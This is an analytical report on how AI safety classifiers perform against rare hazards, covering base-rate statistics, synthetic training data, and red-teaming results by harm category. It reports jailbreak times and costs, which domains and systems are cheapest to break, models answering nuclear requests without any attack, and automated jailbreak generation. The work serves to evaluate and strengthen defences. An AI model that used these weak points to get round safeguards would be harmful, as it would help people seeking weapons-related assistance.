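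Suppose the same developer collects 30 real harmful requests and the detector catches all of them. If its true miss rate is *q*, the probability of this result is (1 − *q*)³⁰, which is 5% when *q* is 9.5%. The test therefore can't rule out a miss rate of nearly 10%. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% would take 299 examples with no misses.

At a rate of one harmful request per million, 30 million requests would contain only 30 examples, and someone would still have to find them. Reviewing flagged requests doesn't reveal the misses, because those are the harmful requests the detector didn't flag. Developers can therefore hardly measure the miss rate for the rarest hazards on real traffic, and have to write their own test requests.

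The false-alarm rate is much easier to measure than the miss rate. When almost no requests are harmful, nearly every flag is a false alarm, so the share of traffic flagged is a good estimate of the false-alarm rate. Developers can therefore know quite precisely how often a safeguard for a rare hazard flags harmless requests while knowing little about how often it misses harmful ones.

### When a hazard has few harmless neighbours

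The worked example is too pessimistic for some hazards because it gives every harmless request the same chance of a false alarm. A detector for nuclear weapons is far more likely to flag a question about reactors than a request for a poem. Its overall false-alarm rate is roughly

*F* = share of requests on neighbouring topics × false-alarm rate on those topics

plus whatever false alarms occur elsewhere. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one harmless request in 10,000 is about nuclear technology, and that the detector flags 1% of these and nothing else. The overall false-alarm rate is then one in a million. In 10 million requests, the detector would raise about ten false alarms and catch 9.5 of the ten harmful requests, so about half of its flags would be right even at the lowest base rate in the table.

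In the study of hijacked agents, the detector's precision depended heavily on how difficult the harmless cases were. With attacks held at 2% of cases, precision was 11.7% when the rest were ordinary harmless cases and 3.9% when they were harmless cases chosen to be difficult.

Harmless questions come close to the subject of chemical weapons more often than to that of nuclear weapons, because many people ask about chemistry. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested a version of Anthropic's first system of that name that looked for chemical-weapons content. It increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of ordinary Claude traffic. It blocked 3.4% of users' chemistry questions in addition to those the model itself refused. It also wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a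 much harder science test. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, so some of them reflect the classifier's limited understanding rather than a real overlap between harmless and dangerous chemistry.

The figure for ordinary traffic is imprecise. The increase amounts to only 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and Anthropic notes that it was not statistically significant. Chemistry probably doesn't account for all of the increase, because at a false-alarm rate of 3.4% it would have to make up about 11% of all traffic. Sharma and colleagues also trained the classifiers to block attempts to teach the model a cipher, whatever the subject, and this may explain some of the rest.

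### Finding rare examples in real traffic

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022) describes an early OpenAI moderation system that dealt with rare categories. Self-harm appeared in only 0.04% of sampled user prompts, and hateful threats in 0.017%. Someone reading prompts at random would therefore need to read about 176,000 to find 30 hateful threats.

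The researchers used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose the next examples for people to label. The classifier scored 500,000 prompts, and the researchers selected about 2,000 of them. Some were random, some had high scores, and some had scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. They then trained a new classifier with the added labels and repeated the process. Hateful threats made up 0.67% of the prompts chosen this way, compared with 0.03% of randomly chosen ones. That is about 13 in every 2,000 instead of fewer than one. The method works less well for a kind of threat that the classifier confidently scores as harmless, because only the random part of the selection would find it.

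For categories with almost no examples, the researchers had the language model GPT-3 write some. A prompt might ask for a forum post about self-harm by a teenager's friend that avoids the word "self-harm". People then labelled the results, which helped train the first classifier, and later examples improved it on rare subcategories. But performance fell when the researchers added twice as much unchecked synthetic text as they had labelled data.

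The table compares each category's frequency in random samples of traffic with the classifier's AUPRC, which averages precision over all thresholds. A perfect classifier scores 1. The first version of the classifier used only public data, the second added synthetic data, and the third also added 60,000 labelled prompts from real traffic.

| Category | Frequency | Public data | With synthetic data | With real traffic |
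|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Graphic violence | 0.25% | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 0.592 | 0.779 | 0.911 |
| Hate | 0.17% | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |

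With all the data, the rank correlation between frequency and AUPRC was zero. Hateful threats were the rarest category, yet the classifier did much better on them than on harassment, which was 18 times as common. Hateful threats are a subcategory of hate, so the classifier may have learned about them from other hateful text.

A shortage of training examples did matter, however. The researchers had trouble finding public datasets on self-harm and graphic violence, and these were the two weakest categories in the version trained on public data. Real examples raised the self-harm score from 0.086 to 0.621. Since more examples removed most of that early failure, that part was due to neglect rather than an inherent weakness, as defined here. The synthetic examples barely helped with self-harm, probably because many of them were meant to stop the classifier from treating any mention of certain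 groups as hateful.

### Replacing real examples with synthetic ones

Anthropic relied much more heavily on synthetic data, which it generated from its written rules. Sharma and colleagues took a model that had been trained to be helpful but not to refuse, and used it to write requests and answers on each harmful and harmless subject in the rules. They removed accidental refusals, then translated and paraphrased the rest and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks.

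More training data and more kinds of rewriting made the classifiers better at catching attacks. Adding synthetic harmless examples to an existing pool of ordinary harmless text also improved robustness, by more than 40%, because the examples taught the classifiers to tell harmful requests from similar harmless ones.

An early prototype refused about 44% of Claude's traffic, which would have made it unusable. The improved version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. These attempts all concerned ten chemical-weapons questions the researchers had chosen, so the result doesn't show how often the system would miss a real attacker who asked about something else. Anthropic also paid outside experts to try to defeat the system.

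Synthetic training data can distort a classifier's scores. Unsafe examples made up 39% of the final training set for *DT-Guard*, a far higher share than in ordinary traffic. If a classifier's scores are accurate probabilities for its training data, the developer can convert them for another base rate:

odds in use = odds from the score × (base-rate odds in use / base-rate odds in training)

If a classifier were trained on data that is 39% unsafe and the true base rate of harmful requests were one in a million, a request that scored 99% would have about a one in 6,500 chance of being harmful. Anthropic chooses thresholds that give an acceptable refusal rate on collections of user conversations, instead of relying on the raw scores.

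The 2026 successor reduces the cost of false alarms by checking traffic in two stages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a probe that reads the activations of the model it protects. The probe costs almost nothing to run, so it can screen every exchange. It passes suspicious ones to a separate classifier, and the system bases its decision on a weighted combination of both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

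In a month-long trial run in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of requests for a second check, and the full system flagged 0.05%. For 10 million requests, that would be 550,000 second checks and 5,000 blocked requests. If ten of the 10 million were harmful and the system caught them all, only 0.2% of the blocked requests would be harmful. The base-rate problem therefore remains, but users would now get one wrong refusal in about 2,000 requests. Expert attackers also found serious weaknesses less often than in the earlier versions.

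The researchers trained the probe on about a quarter of their synthetic conversations. Adding more did not improve it, so the number of examples was no longer limiting its performance, at least for this hazard.

### The nuclear classifier

Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported Anthropic's announcement of a nuclear classifier on 21 August 2025. Anthropic tested the classifier on a small set of synthetic prompts, which FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts at more than 300. According to Anthropic, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

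These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful. There were no false alarms, so the 3.8% of labels that were wrong must all have been missed harmful prompts. The classifier missed 5.2% of harmful prompts, and 3.8/5.2 is about 73%. If there were 300 prompts in total, about 219 were harmful and 81 harmless. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would then run from about 91% to 97%, and the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.7%.

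*SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial moderation service, handles this uncertainty by calculating precision from the lowest plausible detection rate and the highest plausible false-alarm rate. Otherwise, a detector with no false alarms in a small test would appear to have 100% precision at any base rate. The nuclear classifier's false-alarm rate of 3.7% applies only to harmless requests about nuclear subjects, because the test prompts were about those subjects. The rate would be far too high across all traffic, but if such requests made up one in 10,000, there would be at most about 37 false alarms in 10 million requests.

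Real traffic produced some false alarms, including conversations about events in the Middle East. A later step, which summarised flagged conversations in groups, correctly identified these as discussions of the news. The number of harmless conversations that resemble harmful ones can therefore change suddenly, and a second check can help when it does. The classifier also caught deliberately harmful prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. This is encouraging, but it doesn't measure the miss rate for real users.

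### Accuracy and the number of examples

Rare categories should have lower accuracy if a shortage of examples is the main difficulty. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) provides a check on this. Howard, Su and colleagues trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's activations to tell ten harm categories apart, using 10,583 harmful prompts, and tested it on 982 others. The last column shows the AUPRC expected from random guessing, which equals the category's share of the test prompts.

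| Category | Test prompts | AUROC | AUPRC | AUPRC from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal planning | 500 | 0.961 | 0.962 | 0.51 |
| Violence | 175 | 0.904 | 0.766 | 0.18 |
| Hate | 173 | 0.972 | 0.930 | 0.18 |
| Harassment | 151 | 0.889 | 0.639 | 0.15 |
| Controlled substances | 110 | 0.937 | 0.832 | 0.11 |
| Sexual content | 99 | 0.943 | 0.828 | 0.10 |
| Privacy | 99 | 0.963 | 0.898 | 0.10 |
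| Profanity | 98 | 0.938 | 0.809 | 0.10 |
| Guns and illegal weapons | 62 | 0.918 | 0.700 | 0.06 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 38 | 0.949 | 0.916 | 0.04 |

Detection was not generally worse for smaller categories. The rank correlation between category size and AUROC is 0.02. For AUPRC it is 0.21, which could easily be chance with ten categories, and some correlation is expected anyway because random guessing gets a higher AUPRC in larger categories. Self-harm was the smallest category but had the third-highest AUPRC, while harassment was the fourth-largest and had the lowest score on both measures. Harassment was also OpenAI's second-weakest category in 2022, even with real training examples. It may be hard to define, since the same words can be a joke between friends or an attack on a stranger.

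But none of these categories is rare in the way that requests about obscure weapons are. If the training prompts had the same mix of categories as the test prompts, about 400 of them concerned self-harm, and Howard and colleagues left out the dataset's smallest categories. Every prompt was also harmful, so the probe only had to tell kinds of harm apart, not harmful requests from harmless ones.

Iris Content Guard has separate categories for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. The table shows how many harmful items it caught in some of its 14 categories when it was allowed to flag at most 5% of all safe items. The numbers of test items are in brackets.

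| Category | Requests caught | Responses caught |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 81.5% (130) | 87.6% (97) |
| Chemical weapons | 61.1% (157) | 91.7% (120) |
| Radiological and nuclear | 76.6% (94) | 95.8% (48) |
| Fraud | 87.5% (88) | 100.0% (75) |
| Hate and harassment | 85.0% (113) | 94.9% (59) |
| Self-harm | 75.3% (93) | 93.2% (74) |
| Violence | 77.1% (96) | 86.2% (58) |
| All 14 categories | 78.6% (1,479) | 93.2% (1,040) |

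Iris Content Guard was clearly weak on chemical-weapons requests, but it caught biological and nuclear requests at about its average rate. The weakness seems specific to this classifier, since another model, Qwen3.8-27B, caught 65.6% of chemical-weapons requests under the same limit, close to its own average of 66.1%. Qwen3.8-27B also caught 74.5% of nuclear requests. Overlap with ordinary chemistry may contribute to Iris Content Guard's weakness. It would also explain why the classifier did much better on responses, which show whether a model gave dangerous details.

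Ovalle and colleagues limited the number of negative examples to protect rare categories in training. A record labelled as fraud would normally also count as a negative example for nuclear weapons and every other category, so a rare category would have far more negative examples than positive ones. They instead used each harmful record as a negative example for at most one unrelated category, and never gave a category more of these negatives than it had positives. The test set has a similar number of items for every category, so it doesn't show which categories were rare in training or how much these limits helped.

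Poor definitions can also lower a category's scores. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) compared five classifiers of very different sizes, including two versions of Meta's Llama Guard 3. All five scored lowest on the same three of seven categories, at 0.29 to 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper attributes this to the category definitions rather than the models' capacity. But some of the small models were trained on a larger model's labels, so they may also have copied its mistakes.

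These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the number of examples, because the categories also differ in difficulty. *Case as Judge* (2026) isolated it in a moderation system that compares new content with a library of labelled past cases. The library always held 40,000 cases, but the researchers changed how evenly these were divided among the labels. When the largest label went from the same size as the smallest to eight times its size, the share of content that the system identified correctly for its worst label fell from 76.6% to 51.4%. Rarity among the examples therefore makes detection worse even when everything else stays the same, and at a ratio far less extreme than in real traffic.

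Near-duplicates lowered the system's performance about as much as uneven labels did. When they made up 75% of the library, the system's average score across labels fell from 83.8% to 69.5%, compared with 69.3% with the uneven labels. A developer who fills a rare category with thousands of synthetic examples may therefore gain little if they are all variations on the same few requests.

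## Tests of deployed systems by harm category

In several tests of deployed AI systems, testers found it hardest to get harmful help with biological weapons, though presumably few users ask about them. On one system, experts needed 5 hours to get past the safeguards for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A rare category can therefore have the strongest safeguards. However, much of this protection seems to come from filters around the model, and developers have built strong filters for only a few hazards.

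### Expert time by harm category

The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, but the time required varied greatly. The table shows the comparisons it published in December 2025.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes (older system) | Over 7 hours (newer system) |
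| Two developers' recent systems, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| One system, two kinds of request | 10 minutes (other misuse) | 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| Open-weight and well-defended closed systems | 20 minutes (open-weight) | 5 hours (closed) |

In the first comparison, a publicly known vulnerability was enough to break the older system, while the newer one required a new attack. The new attack took longer and was slightly less reliable. According to the UK AI Security Institute, it worked on 89% of biological requests, compared with 98% for the jailbreak of the older system.

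The comparison within one system tests the hypothesis best, because the developer and the pretraining text were the same for both kinds of request. If rarity made safeguards fragile whatever the developer did, biological misuse should have been easier to unlock than more common kinds of misuse, but unlocking it took 30 times as long. This assumes that the other requests were more common, and the institute doesn't say what they were about or how often users send them.

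Xander Davies, whose team runs these tests, says in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, that the 5-hour figure applies to a narrow set of biological requests that the developer had set out to protect. He also calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". The institute has tested more than 30 systems and chose these examples to show how uneven safeguards are, so the typical gap may be smaller.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

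A larger comparison from July 2026 found the same pattern. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four systems for FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, using 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques and 500 guided by experts. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in a domain, and estimated how much an attacker with their tools would have to spend to find one.

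Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had no universal jailbreaks in any of the five domains. The table shows the estimated costs for the other two systems.

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |

"Over $14,200" means the researchers found no universal jailbreak. If one exists, they are 95% confident that finding it this way would cost at least that much. Biology was therefore at least 24 times as expensive to break as any other domain on either system.

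The order of the other four domains is much less certain. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5's cyber safeguards at $24 and calls cyber the model's weakest domain. But in the table, which corrects for near-duplicate jailbreaks and includes the cost of confirming that one works, cyber is the most expensive of the four to break. So the results can't show whether safeguards for nuclear weapons, a rare subject, are weaker than those for cyberattacks.

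Errors by the automated judge could also have exaggerated biology's lead. When Timm and colleagues compared its verdicts with human labels, it had missed 20 of 60 successful biological answers. At that rate, an attack that worked every time would score only about 67%, too low to count as universal. But the judge also missed 27% of successful answers about explosives, which would limit scores to 73%, and the researchers still found universal jailbreaks in that category. The miss rate is probably lower, then, for the most effective attacks. The judge had also recorded ten universal jailbreaks for biology on an earlier model, Grok 4.3.

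All ten had disappeared in Grok 4.5, while the other four domains had about as many universal jailbreaks as before or more. A general improvement in the model should have helped in every domain. The most likely explanation is that xAI, which makes Grok, worked specifically on biology, although the tests don't show what it changed.

### Why biology is ahead

The UK AI Security Institute attributes differences between systems mainly to developer effort. Davies explains the gap between 5 hours and 10 minutes on the same system the same way. Companies had invested in separate classifiers and extra training for some misuse requests.

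The institute also checked whether more capable models are harder to attack by comparing models' scores on GPQA, a difficult science test, with the average success rate of attacks from a public competition. More capable models tended to be slightly more robust, but capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The differences were small compared with the fortyfold increase in attack time between the two systems released six months apart.

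This is indirect evidence against the hypothesis. A model that does better on hard science questions presumably also represents obscure scientific concepts better. If poor representation were the main cause of weak safeguards, capability should have had a larger effect on how well the safeguards held. But the competition covered many kinds of harmful request, and an average over all kinds could hide a stronger relationship for the rare ones.

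The institute also pointed to overlap with harmless uses. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, makes a similar argument in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode about the leaderboard. He thinks the line between safe and dangerous requests is clearer in biology than in chemistry. International conventions already list the main chemical weapons, so the sensitive information is how to make them, which overlaps heavily with ordinary manufacturing. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes a benchmark for this problem, in which the same chemistry answer could support either legitimate research or an attack.

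Overlap may explain the difference between biology and chemistry, but not the result for radiological and nuclear weapons. Few people have a legitimate reason to ask for detailed help in that domain, yet both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were cheap to break there. Gleave's other explanation, that developers started with biology, fits better. Their voluntary commitments concentrated on it, and safeguards take about a year of repeated testing to become good enough for a public product, so safeguards for the other domains may simply be at an earlier stage.

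### Filters and the model's own refusals

These tests measured whole systems, so a filter that blocks requests before the model sees them could make a category very secure even if the model's own refusals are weak. Timm and colleagues sent technical requests with no jailbreak and recorded how often each system blocked them before they reached the model. The last column shows how many of the 36 requests in each domain Grok 4.5 answered at least once in ten tries.

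| Domain | Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked | Grok 4.5 blocked | GPT-5.6 Sol blocked | Requests Grok 4.5 answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 97.2% | 80.6% | 80.6% | 1 of 36 |
| Chemical | 2.8% | 38.9% | 2.8% | 0 of 36 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 0.0% | 2.8% | 19.9% | 7 of 36 |
| Explosives | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.6% | 4 of 36 |
| Cyber | 0.0% | 0.0% | 80.6% | 3 of 36 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's filter blocked nearly all the biological requests and almost nothing else, and biology was also the domain where the system was hard to break. The stronger protection against biological requests on Gemini and Grok may therefore come mostly from the filters. In the MLCommons tests, which used only open-weight models, safeguards for indiscriminate weapons were about average under attack. Researchers would have to switch off a closed system's filters to measure how well the model itself refuses biological requests,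 and usually only the developer can do that.

Still, the filters are trained classifiers, so their success shows that developers could build good ones despite a shortage of real requests. Other defences can work too. GPT-5.6 Sol blocked only 2.8% of the chemical requests before the model responded, but the researchers found no universal jailbreak for chemistry in that system either. Its defence must have come from the model's own refusals or from later checks.

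Timm and colleagues also asked each model to label the requests as harmful or harmless. This is closer to a test of representation, because a model that represents nuclear hazards poorly should sometimes fail to recognise a dangerous request about them. All but one of the 1,440 labels across the four models were "harmful", and the exception was for a request about explosives. The researchers counted blocked and refused requests as "harmful", so the result means little for biology or for Claude Fable 5, which blocked every request in every domain. But Gemini's filter let through all 36 technical requests about radiological and nuclear weapons, and the model labelled every one as harmful.

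Safeguards on Gemini and Grok therefore seem to fail mostly for reasons other than not recognising the hazard. Grok 4.5 also labelled all 36 radiological and nuclear requests harmful, yet it answered seven of them without any attack. This evidence is weak partly because the check used only harmful requests, so a model that labelled everything harmful would have done just as well. A jailbreak might also disguise a request so that the model no longer recognises it as harmful.

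Of these results, Grok's seven answers about radiological and nuclear weapons come closest to supporting the hypothesis, since that domain is probably the rarest of the five in users' requests. But Grok answered only three more requests there than it did about explosives, and that difference could easily be chance. When requests openly stated a harmful intention, no model answered any of them without a jailbreak, in any domain. This fits the suggestion from theory that rare technical content matters mainly when nothing else in the request looks dangerous.

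The UK AI Security Institute likewise found that coverage within a single misuse category can be uneven, with systems answering some malicious requests directly. Grok 4.5 gave an unsafe answer to one plain biological request, even though none of 1,500 jailbreaks worked across biology as a whole. Rarity might still matter within a category, because a developer can train heavily on well-known pathogens and miss an obscure one, which would hardly change the category's average. Neither the institute nor FAR.AI reports whether the requests that got through were about more obscure hazards.

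### Which hazards receive the effort

If effort matters this much, protection against a rare hazard depends on whether developers have chosen to work on it. Their public safety policies, which describe how they will test for and respond to severe risks, give some indication of which hazards they have chosen. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the threats that 12 developers' policies cover. The table shows how many policies include each hazard, with one policy's "biochemical weaponization" counted as both biological and chemical, and another's malware counted as a cyber threat.

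| Hazard | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 11 |
| Cyberattacks | 11 |
| Chemical weapons | 9 |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | 6 |
| Manipulation or persuasion | 2 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 1 |
| Conventional explosives | 0 |

Developers seem to choose these hazards for their severity, which favors rare ones. Nearly every policy covers biological weapons, while none lists ordinary fraud. Researchers concentrate on the same hazards. For example, *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (Duan, Kara and colleagues, 2026) surveys current safeguards with a focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and cyberattacks. But developers' policies cover only the most severe risks. A company whose policy omits explosives may still forbid help with them in its ordinary usage rules and train its models to refuse it, so the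 table is only a rough guide to how much effort developers put into each hazard.

The leaderboard results show that the domains a company's policy covers only roughly match those where its systems are hard to break. The policies of xAI and Google DeepMind both cover chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks, but their systems were cheap to break in all of those domains. OpenAI's policy covers biological and chemical weapons and cybersecurity but not radiological or nuclear weapons, yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for radiological or nuclear weapons on GPT-5.6 Sol.

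The safeguards held against a rare hazard that was not on OpenAI's published list of priorities, as one would expect if refusal and general monitoring carry over from other harms. But OpenAI may have worked on the hazard without listing it, and METR's comparison dates from seven months before the tests. FAR.AI also deliberately used basic attacks, and none that adapt to the system's responses.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested two threats that the policies in METR's list don't cover. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) describes the covert tests from spring 2026. The GAO randomly assigned two of the four systems to a scenario about an improvised bomb and the other two to one about a physical attack on the electrical grid. All four produced plans that the GAO judged feasible,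 each in under 12 hours.

The GAO's results show that systems from all four developers could fail on hazards outside the main list. They don't show that safeguards for those hazards were weaker than those for biological weapons, because the GAO didn't include a biological scenario. Twelve hours is also longer than the institute's experts needed to break even a well-defended system. Bombs are a familiar subject in text, so these hazards aren't rare, even though the policies omit them. None of the tests covered a hazard that is both obscure and absent from every developer's list, where the hypothesis would be most worrying.

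### Later tests and better reporting

Safeguards for biology are strong only in comparison with those for other harm categories. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reports that researchers at Cisco, a technology company, got biological-weapons information from major chatbots within five turns of conversation. No model resisted fully, and attack success rates reached 88%. Cisco published this in the same month that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of its four systems. Both results can be right, because an attacker can adapt to the model's answers over several turns, while FAR.AI's attacks were fixed.

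Expert time may also become a less meaningful measure of safeguard strength as attacks become automated. In February 2026, the UK's AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a program can search for jailbreaks, breaking the safeguards for a category that once took an expert 5 hours might take very little human work, although the attacker would still need to pay for computing and avoid detection.

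On the newest systems, biology no longer stands out. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. Its latest results, from November 2026, include three models with scores for both chemical and biological weapons:

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
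| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |

Biological attacks succeeded slightly more often on all three. Developers may have extended their strongest safeguards to chemistry, which would fit Gleave's account of biology coming first. But Gray Swan's measure differs from FAR.AI's, and Gray Swan's biological attacks may be harder to resist. Success rates vary more between models than between these two hazards. In Gray Swan's November competition, they ranged from 0.3% for the most robust of 24 models to 11.4% for the least robust, while the largest gap between chemistry and biology in the table is about twofold. The tracker has no separate risk area for radiological weapons, nuclear weapons or explosives.

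Better reporting by developers would make these comparisons easier. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers test their safeguards on shared benchmarks and give separate results for each category of biological risk. These results could reveal the kind of gap the institute found, where a system refuses most requests in a category but answers a few directly. The report also recommends giving false-alarm rates on harmless requests, which would show whether a developer had achieved its results by blocking most requests about biology.

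Two further recommendations could help to distinguish the effects of a model's own refusals from those of its filters. Developers would report results for each major version of a product and give vetted researchers less restricted access as models become more capable. Results for the same model with and without its biology filter, for example, could show outsiders how much the refusals contribute. However, the proposal covers only biological misuse, the category that developers already protect most heavily. Testing the hypothesis would require the same figures for nuclear weapons, explosives and more obscure hazards, along with a measure of how rare each one is.
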